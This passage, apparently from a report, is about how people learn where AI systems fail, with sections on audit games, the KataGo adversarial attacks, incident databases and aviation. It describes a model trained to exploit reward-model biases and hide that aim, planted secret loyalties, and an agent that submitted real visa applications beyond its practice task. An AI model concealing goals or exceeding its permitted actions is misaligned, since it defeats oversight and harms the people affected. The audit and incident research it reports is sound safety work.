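The new model is clearly better overall, with 25 errors instead of 40. But it fails on 10 questions that the old one got right, and people who had learned to trust the system on those questions may not notice. The two models must have answered all 10 differently, so the company can find these failures by reading the answers to every question on which the models differ. At most 50 questions meet that condition, and nobody needs to know the correct answers in advance.

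The comparison is harder for reports or conversations, because two good answers rarely use the same words. An AI system can separate differences of substance from differences of wording, though it will make mistakes. The same model may also answer differently from one run to the next, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the new version is worse. When both models give the same wrong answer, the comparison misses the error, which is a serious gap because language models have many errors in common.

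### Tests with a known answer

If an investigation of a real model finds nothing, either the model is sound or the investigators missed a problem. Researchers can tell the difference by hiding a flaw in a model and asking others to find it, much as they can plant errors to measure how many a reviewer catches.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran such an exercise in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented biases in *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving high scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit many of these biases, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents. It had acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, and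 they also trained it not to admit this.

Four teams who did not know how the model had been trained had three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found its hidden aim. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it. Because only one team had such limited access, the result is weak evidence about how much access matters. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the model's biases, and a real flaw might not be documented that way.

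Anthropic later gave the same problem to an AI investigator and reported the results in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025). The investigator found the hidden aim in only 13% of single investigations. When another AI system combined the findings of many investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. So when a single AI investigation finds no problem, that is weak evidence that there is none.

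*AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and doesn't admit to it when asked. The researchers gave an AI investigator different sets of tools and compared how often it succeeded with each set. One set drew on Petri, which ran 106 standard scenarios three times on each model. A judge scored the resulting conversations, roughly 318 per model, for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and the investigator could read the 50 with the highest scores.

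The investigator did best with tools that only required conversing with the model, especially those that used other AI models to write varied questions. Tools for examining the model's internal workings sometimes helped, but less. This seems to contradict the 2025 exercise, but the human teams there could also search the training data, which may have mattered more than seeing inside the model. In AuditBench, some tools that revealed useful evidence when tested on their own didn't help the investigator succeed. An investigator can find evidence of a flaw without recognising what it means, like the programmers who produced evidence of a defect and overlooked it.

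Investigators also succeeded more often when a model had learned the planted behaviour from documents describing it than when it had learned from examples. Success on planted flaws may therefore be a poor guide to success on flaws that arise by accident. The investigators also knew there was something to find, and somebody had thought of every planted flaw in advance.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

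Programs that play the board game Go had a weakness that nobody had planted or foreseen. By 2022 the best programs had been far stronger than any human for years. They had improved by playing millions of games against themselves, and professionals studied their moves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs.

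Their first successful opponent got KataGo to pass too early, when the rules for scoring computer games gave the opponent the win. Go players objected that people would have scored the same position as an easy win for KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from making this mistake and trained the opponent again.

This time it found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The opponent let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then slowly surrounded KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but otherwise played so badly that human amateurs could beat it.

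Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the trained opponent's games. In early 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that he had won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. He made moves elsewhere on the board to draw KataGo's replies away while he completed the circle, and said that a human player would easily have spotted the danger. The trained opponent won only a few per cent of its games against other leading programs, because it had learned to beat KataGo in particular, but a person who understood the method could adapt it to beat them too.

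KataGo's developers began to include such positions in its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. Some of the defences protected against known attacks, but the researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program:

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained opponent |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
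| Repeated rounds of training new opponents and defending against them | 81% |
| A different kind of neural network | 78% |

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same encirclement. At best, the defended programs had learned to handle particular examples, but not the general principle that a surrounded ring can be captured.

Random sampling would almost certainly have missed the problem, however many games an auditor checked, because strong players don't normally play the moves that lead to these positions. The trained opponent found them because it was rewarded only for beating KataGo, not for playing well in general, just as the workers in *Beat the Machine* earned most for finding errors the model made with confidence. But an automatic search also needs a way to check whether it has succeeded. In Go, the result of the game shows this, but an AI investigator that reads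 a business report has to rely on a judge that may overlook the error.

The case also shows that people can learn to exploit a failure they would not have found themselves. Go experts with years of experience with these programs had not foreseen the weakness, because the losing positions look easy to a human player. Once Pelrine had examples to study, he worked out what they had in common and used it against programs the search had never targeted. Most people who use AI at work have no such collection of failures and have to learn from the few mistakes they happen to notice.

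## How individuals learn where an AI fails

People can learn quickly from an AI's mistakes if they see many of them and find out about each one immediately. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, created these conditions in an online experiment with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots. They then saw which colour an AI said had the most dots, and how confident it was, such as 70%. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned one cent for each correct judgement. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the animation didn't help, and participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

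The AI was right half the time in every version of the experiment, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy varied. The table shows how often, in the first and last ten rounds, participants correctly judged whether the AI was right.

| The AI's confidence | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A fair guide to accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
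| Reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely error | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. Based on the settings Li and Steyvers report, this AI was right about a quarter of the time when it gave 70% confidence, and about 95% of the time when it gave 80%. Participants therefore had to learn to believe it only at 80% or above.

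Many people never mastered the reversed version. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of that group got no more than 60% of their judgements right, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. The true share who didn't learn may be slightly higher, since someone who guessed would beat 60% about one time in eight. On average, those who failed had come to ignore the AI's confidence but hadn't worked out that they should read it in reverse.

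### How one mistake changes a belief

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person believes that it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The number *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much weight they give to its confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the confidence at face value. A negative *w* means the person treats high confidence as a warning.

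After each round, the person compares the result with what they expected. The surprise is *δ* = *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then adjust both numbers:

new *b* = *b* + *α*ᵇ × *δ*

new *w* = *w* + *α*ʷ × *δ* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

The learning rates *α*ᵇ and *α*ʷ determine how much one surprise changes each number. They can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong in that round.

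On average, participants started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose that the overconfident AI now gives an answer with 70% confidence. Since log(0.7 / 0.3) is about 0.85, the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.85 ≈ 1.18, which corresponds to a belief of 77%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the surprise is −0.77. After wrong answers, the average learning rates in this group were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for weight, so

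new *b* = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.77 ≈ 0.25

new *w* = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.77 × 0.85 ≈ 0.66.

The next time the AI gives 70% confidence, the person believes it with probability 69% instead of 77%.

After 50 rounds, average trust in this group had fallen to −1.9, but the weight on confidence had risen to about 2.8. With these values, belief in an answer given with 60% confidence falls from 71% to about a third, while belief in one given with 80% confidence rises from 83% to 88%. People had become more selective about which answers they believed, as well as more suspicious overall. The model is an approximation, and it matched people's actual judgements in 75% of rounds.

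Few jobs offer conditions for learning as good as those in Li and Steyvers's study. Participants saw about 25 mistakes in roughly nine minutes. The reviewer in the earlier example learns of only 8 serious errors per 1,000 reports and would need more than 3,000 reports to learn of 25. Participants also had nothing else to keep track of, and the number beside every answer nearly gave the solution away.

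In an experiment with 110 people, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) varied how well an AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, while keeping its accuracy at 66%. When the confidence carried no information, participants were right 67% of the time after seeing the AI's advice. When it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, they were right 78% of the time. Participants did equally well with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but had similarly informative confidence. The groups had only 21 to 23 people each, but the results suggest that users can gain more from informative confidence than from a modest improvement in accuracy.

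### Which failures people can learn

Without a reliable confidence score, people have to work out from the tasks themselves where an AI fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a person's mental model of an AI as a rule that sorts every possible input by whether the person trusts the AI to get it right. The AI's *error boundary* separates the inputs it actually gets right from those it gets wrong. In a companion paper on mental models and team performance, Bansal and colleagues found that people work better with an AI whose error boundary is simple and consistent.

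People can learn from experience where an AI system fails only if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose a system misreads every invoice in a foreign currency, and these make up 2% of a company's invoices. A clerk who notices three mistakes may see what they have in common and check every foreign-currency invoice from then on. If the system instead misreads a random 2% of invoices, the clerk can learn the error rate but not which invoices to check.

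Combinations of conditions are harder to learn. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people commanded units in a battle game with an AI's help. The researchers had made the AIs fail in particular situations. One stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who noticed only the enemy's position would often see the AI succeed with an enemy in that corner, and might conclude that its failures were random.

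Players who understood the failures got better results with the AI, partly because they knew when to switch it off. They could also move their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left, so that the AI never faced the situation it couldn't handle. Office workers can do something similar by splitting a long document into parts or converting a table into a format the AI reads well. But the players who understood the failures may also have been better at the game overall, which would make this knowledge look more valuable than it was.

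*Brittle AI* concludes that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may be a better teammate than a more capable one that fails in complicated ways. This is plausible when people must catch the failures themselves, but less so as the more capable AI makes fewer mistakes. A person who catches most of a poor system's errors may still miss more errors than a good system makes in total.

People also need feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists with opposing views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people can develop reliable intuition only where the environment is regular and feedback is quick and clear. Feedback on AI work is often slow or unclear. A programmer finds out within seconds that a program crashes, but an accountant may not discover a wrong formula until the end of the year. A lawyer may learn of a missing precedent only when the other side cites it, and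 an employer will probably never find out that the AI rejected an excellent applicant.

Uneven feedback can give people a false picture of where an AI is weak. Suppose an AI gets 5% of spreadsheets and 5% of summaries wrong, and a user notices 90% of the bad spreadsheets but only 10% of the bad summaries. After 200 of each, the user will have noticed about nine bad spreadsheets and one bad summary. They will probably conclude that the AI is much better at summaries and check those less. More experience of the same kind would make them more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

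### How long it takes to map an AI's weak spots

Even with good feedback, there may be too many kinds of task to try them all. Gans models uneven AI performance by placing tasks along a line, and also models a user learning which tasks the AI does reliably. The user tries the AI on a task and checks the result, which gives a rough measurement of the size of its errors on that task. The user assumes that the AI is similarly reliable on similar tasks, so each test also gives some information about nearby tasks.

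Gans considers a very methodical user, who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about. After *t* tests, let *m* be the user's uncertainty (measured as a variance) about the task they still know least about. Once *m* has fallen to the level of the noise in a single test, Gans shows that

*m* ≤ 4 × *σ*² × *γ* / (*t* − *t*₀),

where *σ*² is the variance of that noise, *t*₀ is the number of tests it took to reach this point, and *γ* is the most information that *t* tests could provide about the whole map. For a simple map, *γ* grows slowly, so dividing by the number of tests soon makes the uncertainty small. For a complicated map, there is always more to find out, so *γ* grows almost as fast as the number of tests.

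How complicated the map is depends mainly on how many independent ways tasks can differ, such as their length, language, subject and format. The table applies the growth rates that Gans quotes to a fairly rough map, one on which reliability can change abruptly between similar tasks. (It uses a smoothness parameter of 1 and ignores minor terms.)

| Ways in which tasks can differ | Increase in tests needed to halve the bound |
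|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4 times |
| 4 | 8 times |
| 10 | 64 times |

A clerk who uses AI for one kind of invoice is near the top of the table and might learn the AI's weak spots in a few weeks. Someone who asks a chatbot about anything that comes up is nearer the bottom. Gans notes that this fits common experience, since people quickly find reliable prompts for structured work but struggle to find them for open-ended tasks.

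Gans's formula guarantees that a methodical user's uncertainty will be no higher than a certain level. Gans calls this a speed limit on mastery, but the formula doesn't prove that nobody could learn faster. For example, someone who correctly guesses that an AI fails on all foreign-currency invoices can skip most of the tests.

Ordinary users probably learn more slowly than the user in Gans's model. Few people deliberately try an AI on the tasks they are least sure about, especially when a mistake could have serious consequences. The model also assumes that the user's measurements are right on average. If the user consistently overlooks a certain kind of error, more tests will make them more confident in a mistaken view of where the AI fails.

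### Tasks that people stop trying

People who give up on an AI for some task stop receiving evidence about how well it does that task. Gans calls this the abstention trap. In his model, a cautious user relies on the AI only if

expected error + (caution × uncertainty) ≤ the largest error they can accept.

Suppose a user can accept an error of up to 10 and has a caution of 2, meaning they add twice their uncertainty to the error they expect. For translating letters, they expect an error of 4 with an uncertainty of 2, which gives 8, so they use the AI. For contracts, they expect an error of 8 with an uncertainty of 3, which gives 14, so they do the work themselves. The developer then releases a better model whose error is 2 on both tasks. The user soon notices that the letters have improved, but they never give the AI a contract, so their figure for contracts could stay at 14 indefinitely.

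A user who avoids using AI for contracts might still learn indirectly that it has improved at them. If they consider letters and contracts similar, seeing AI write better letters will lower the error they expect in contracts, perhaps by enough to make them try AI on one. In Gans's model, improvements therefore go unnoticed only on tasks that seem unrelated to anything the user already does with AI. The model leaves out colleagues, news reports and advertisements, any of which might persuade someone to try again.

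Gans assumes that a new version is never worse than the old one at anything, which makes the user's caution look more wasteful than it often is. Real upgrades can introduce new failures, so someone who has seen this happen has a reason to wait. The easiest way to find out whether the AI has improved at an avoided task is to try it now and then on an example whose answer is already known, such as a contract that a professional translated last year. The bandit rule for finding classifier errors likewise returns occasionally to groups that have looked unpromising.

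### What long-term users have learned

If people learn where an AI fails by using it, long-term users should get better results. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Claude users who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. In February 2026, the long-term users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points among conversations about the same narrow task, such as corporate financial analysis, and about 4 points after also adjusting for the model, the type of use and the user's country.

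The long-term users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude to improve a result, and less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction. They used it more for work and for a wider range of tasks. These findings fit the idea that people learn through use, but Anthropic acknowledges that early users may have been more skilled from the start, and that people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude.

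A gap of this size could arise simply because less successful users leave. Suppose 100 people sign up, and Claude succeeds in 80% of conversations with half of them and 60% with the other half, whose work suits it less well. The average is 70%. Within six months, 10 people from the first half and 30 from the second stop using it. The remaining 60 people average about 73%, although nobody has learned anything. Comparing people within the same task removes part of this effect, but two people who both analyse company finances may still bring very different problems.

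The comparison could also understate what people learn. Someone who discovers that Claude is bad at a certain task and stops asking for it will have a higher success rate, but Anthropic misses that gain when it compares only conversations about the same task. Following the same people from their first day would help separate learning from selection.

A more basic problem is that Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. If it gave a wrong answer and neither it nor the user noticed, the conversation probably counted as a success. The results therefore suggest that experienced users get more of what they ask for, but are weaker evidence that these users know where Claude goes wrong. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more experience of AI agents didn't fix more of the silent defects than people with less.

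People who know more about AI can be worse at judging their own results when they use it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. Participants scored three points higher than a comparison population that took the test without AI, but overestimated their own scores by four points. Those with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

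People who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves most, a pattern called the Dunning–Kruger effect. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from a Finnish research institute, reports that this pattern didn't hold when people used AI. That may be because much of each person's score depended on the AI's ability instead of their own. The study doesn't show that learning about AI causes overconfidence, since confident people may be more inclined to study it. Participants were asked how well they had done overall, which someone can misjudge while still knowing which types of problem the AI tends to get wrong.

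Frequent use does seem to teach people to recognise AI-written text, as Russell and colleagues reported in 2025 in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*. The conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe can explain why people learn this but not where the AI is wrong. A person who asks ChatGPT for a paragraph knows that ChatGPT wrote it, so every answer is a correctly labelled example of its style, but the person often never learns whether the paragraph was true.

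### Teaching people what to expect

Since people learn slowly from their own experience, an employer or school might teach them in advance, through a general course on how AI systems work and fail. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop of this kind with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and improved it if necessary.

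Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but nobody told the pupils that half of these prompts left out important information and so tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

| | With workshop | Without workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
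| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who had attended the course also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and got slightly better final scores. Their answers to questionnaires about AI and about their own thinking didn't reliably predict how they behaved or how well they did. A school that wants to know whether such a course works should watch pupils use an AI instead of asking them how critical they are.

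The workshop may partly have made pupils more suspicious of all prompts. The overall rates in the table imply that pupils' signal detection sensitivity, which measures how well they told good prompts from incomplete ones, was about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it. That would be an improvement from a low level, but the workshop's effect on accepting incomplete prompts did not differ significantly from its effect on accepting good ones. The large difference in follow-up questions is more convincing evidence that the workshop helped.

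The school assigned whole classes to the workshop by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they might have done worse than those who took it. The experiment also didn't test whether pupils could check facts against outside sources or remember the lessons months later. The pupils practised noticing that an answer doesn't fit the question, which is easier than noticing that an answer that does fit is false.

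Other evidence on courses is mixed. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which lessons about machine learning made people more selective instead of more trusting. They relied on a model when it did well and held back when its output was uncertain or flawed. But in the trial described earlier, the physicians who scored lower with flawed advice from ChatGPT had all completed an AI course. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

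Prompting people to reflect on their own thinking while they use AI may also help less than hoped. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared several versions of such support among 704 people. It reports that such feedback led people to hand over less of their thinking to an AI assistant, but they were no better at predicting their scores on a final test, and their confidence was no better a guide to which of their answers were right. On average, participants in every group underestimated their scores, unlike those in the study by Fernandes and colleagues, so how people misjudge themselves evidently depends on what they are asked to judge.

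Haritz and colleagues think schools should let pupils build and change AI systems instead of only using them. They argue that someone who understands how training data shape a model can treat a mistake as a predictable weakness, whereas someone who sees only the output may reject the whole system after one error. They cite a review of 126 school activities about machine learning. Of the 89 it coded for *supervised learning* (training a model on labelled examples), 69 confined pupils to using a finished model, and only 17 let them create or substantially change one. Haritz and colleagues haven't yet tested whether their approach improves pupils' judgement. The approach covers simple models such as decision trees, whose rules a pupil can follow step by step. Understanding those may be of limited help in predicting what a large language model will get wrong.

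A more specific approach teaches people the failures of the system they are about to use. Mozannar and colleagues have developed ways to choose these lessons automatically. In one method, an algorithm selects a small set of examples that shows people when to rely on a classifier and when to trust themselves. A later version looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group as a rule in ordinary words, and people learn the rules before they start work. Experiments found that this training can make people and an AI more accurate together.

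Such lessons give people in an hour the kind of concentrated feedback that Li and Steyvers's participants had, which might otherwise take thousands of outputs to collect. But the lessons can include only failures that someone has already found, and a rule that sounds right may be false, as many of the students' descriptions were in Johnson and colleagues' experiment. If an employer taught such rules without testing them, staff could spend time double-checking work that the AI does no worse than usual.

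## How shared knowledge of AI limits grows and goes out of date

After one person finds an AI failure, others who might encounter it still have to learn about it. Even an easily explained failure can take years to get from the first report into professional rules. The sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca*, over cases that ChatGPT had invented, made headlines worldwide in June 2023. In July 2024 the American Bar Association told US lawyers, in Formal Opinion 512, to understand the limits of their AI tools and check the output. New York's model rule against fabricated citations reached judges almost two years after that.

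Lawyers still submit filings that contain AI errors. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Nineteen involve errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, reportedly including a bankruptcy motion from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Professional guidance requires people to check for known failures, but it can't ensure that everyone does, and it rarely states how often a particular tool fails or on which tasks.

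### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database covers harms and near harms. Volunteers send in mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event under one number. The numbers had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which searches the news automatically and uses language models to classify the results. In early December 2026 it listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm. One of the hazards was a talk in which Greece's prime minister warned students about deepfakes, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI systems fail.

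*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a harm must pass to enter an incident database. People must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition of an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's shocking answer has a 90% chance of passing each filter, while a credit-scoring error in a country with few journalists has a 30% chance. The database would include 53% of such answers (0.9⁶) but 0.07% of such scoring errors (0.3⁶).

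Silent errors usually go unrecorded because nobody notices them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, points out that slow-building harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, also tend to go unrecorded because no single event makes the news. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that journalists tend to pass over technical failures in which nobody dies, and that a report can take months to enter a database.

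Many of Atherton's 148 incidents are irrelevant to a reviewer who wants to know where AI makes mistakes. About half are in groups that consist mostly of cases where people used AI for scams, political manipulation, sexual images and other fakes.

Nor does a rising count show that AI is getting worse. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

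amount of AI use × harms per use × share of harms recorded.

If AI use had tripled in a year and the share of harms recorded had stayed the same, a 50% rise in recorded harms would mean that harms per use had halved. The share recorded also changes with the editors' interests. Atherton explains that the database gained a cluster of incidents from Kosovo because he went looking for them, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as evidence of how often incidents happen.

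A single entry can also represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for entries about chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 2 for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 represented about 10,000 to 110,000 cases, because some entries summarised reports about many users.

### What developers disclose

Developers know about failures that never reach the news, and publish some of them in *system cards*, which describe a new model's abilities, tests and risks. Bowkis and colleagues took their figures on cheating and false claims of success from these cards. System cards are more systematic than news reports, but each one covers only the tests that the developer chose to run, mostly before release, and to publish, so an accountant can't learn from it how the model handles foreign-currency invoices.

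Company filings are even less informative. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) counted 9,001 incidents since 2016 across three databases, after removing duplicates and mere hazards. It could compare 1,901 of these with the risks that the companies involved had described to US investors. In half of the cases, the company had never mentioned that type of risk. Filings mentioned the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to independent news media. The companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. An incident counted as covered if the company had mentioned its risk type, one of only 24 broad types, so even filings that covered an incident may have taught readers very little about it.

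Two developers disclosed more incidents in the autumn of 2026. Hospodářské noviny's *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence* reports that OpenAI called its earlier reporting less systematic than ideal, described six previously undisclosed incidents, and promised to publish future ones even before it understands them. In October, Anthropic disclosed that when a practice copy of a US government form failed to load, a model went looking for the form, found the real one on a State Department website, and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House then told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and that federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling them. Anyone who tests agents on practice websites can now check whether an agent turns to the real site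 when the practice one fails to load, which few would have thought to check before.

The law requires companies to report only some AI failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Mengesha and colleagues write that EU authorities have no duty to publish the reports they receive, so a regulator may learn of a failure that users never hear about. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the detailed records needed to explain a failure usually stay with the company.

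Near misses, in which someone catches an error before it does harm, are especially likely to go unrecorded because journalists have nothing to report. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that organisations give staff an easy, protected way to report them, and use the reports to improve tests and instructions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

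### Pilots and their autopilots

Aviation has the most experience with near-miss reports, and pilots needed them to understand their own automation. Airliners introduced in the 1980s could climb, turn and descend automatically in many *modes*, and the same number could mean different things in different modes. *Mode confusion* occurs when pilots believe the system is in one mode while it is in another. In a 1989 study for NASA by the psychologist Earl Wiener, 55% of Boeing 757 pilots said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft.

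In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators could not be certain why, but the crew may have entered "33" to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the system was in a mode where that meant 3,300 feet per minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings no longer looked alike.

Pilots could also report confusion that had not led to an accident. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses this system as an example for AI. According to *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), aviation staff can report near misses without fear of discipline except in cases of gross negligence. The paper credits such reporting with contributing to a 95% fall in commercial aviation deaths over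 two decades. But aircraft, navigation and training also improved, so the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to reporting.

In 1996 an FAA team studied accidents, incident reports and interviews, and recommended changes in cockpit design and training. In 2013 an expert group found that pilots still misunderstood automation modes and sometimes relied too much on automation, and the FAA advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Describing the problem properly had taken more than a decade, and after three decades it was still not fully solved.

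Even aviation's records have gaps. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites an analysis that found published final reports for only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023. It also cites interviews with pilots in Greece who said that fear of blame and career damage discourages reporting. Employees who fear that reporting an AI failure will reveal their own careless checking have the same reason to keep quiet.

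### Two generations of computer-aided mammography

Radiologists had less chance to learn from experience, because they seldom find out which cancers they missed. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration approved software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, after its makers showed that it could mark cancers radiologists had overlooked. Within about ten years, radiologists were using such software for most mammograms in the United States.

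Two large studies then found no clear benefit from the software. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) used data on 222,135 women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth at the centres that adopted the software, but the apparent gain in detection could have been due to chance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered 323,973 women. Radiologists who worked both with and without the software missed more cancers when they used it.

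Newer software has done much better in MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women whose main results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score. Most examinations then went to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

| Study | Cancers found, without and with the computer | Healthy women correctly cleared, without and with the computer |
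|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007 | 80.4%, 84.0% | 90.2%, 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | 87.3%, 85.3% | 91.4%, 91.6% |
| MASAI, 2026 | 73.8%, 80.5% | 98.5%, 98.5% |

Countries differ in how readily they call women back, so the two figures in each cell can be compared only with each other. In MASAI, AI also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, often because screening missed them, were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), but that difference could be due to chance.

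The second large study of computer aids for reading mammograms came 17 years after the first approval, and researchers came to understand the aids through registries that linked each mammogram to later diagnoses. By the 2020s, the conclusion that computer aids don't help was well supported for the old software but was a poor guide to how new software would perform. To correct it, researchers had to run another trial that divided the work between people and the computer differently.

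### Chess engines

Chess players learned where their programs went wrong without registries or regulators. Anyone with a home computer could play as many games as they liked, and the result usually showed whether the program had misjudged the position. In the 1970s the computer scientist Hans Berliner described the *horizon effect*, in which a program that searches a fixed number of moves ahead may make pointless sacrifices that delay a loss just past that limit, and then evaluate the position as if the loss had been avoided. Players also found that programs misjudged blocked positions where nothing happens for dozens of moves. In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then one of the strongest programs, by locking the position and waiting until it gave away pieces to avoid a draw.

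For a while, knowing the weaknesses of chess programs made people valuable partners to them. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against opponents who included grandmasters with computers. The former world champion Garry Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill in guiding the programs. Programs have since improved and lost most of their old weaknesses, and a person who overrules one today usually picks a worse move. Players took about three decades to gather their knowledge of those weaknesses, and better programs made most of it useless within another decade or so.

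In most office work with AI, feedback is slow and incomplete, as it was for radiologists in mammography, and the systems change even faster than chess programs did. By contrast, the cockpit of an Airbus A320 stays largely the same for decades, so one pilot's report can help another pilot ten years later.

### When an update breaks what people know

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* describes how a more accurate model can make its users' decisions worse. A doctor uses an AI that is 95% accurate at predicting which patients will return to hospital, and learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. If the doctor caught all 50 of the old version's errors in 1,000 predictions because she knew where to expect them, but catches none of the new version's 20, the number of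 errors that affect patients rises from 0 to 20.

The paper measures the *compatibility* of an update as

cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right.

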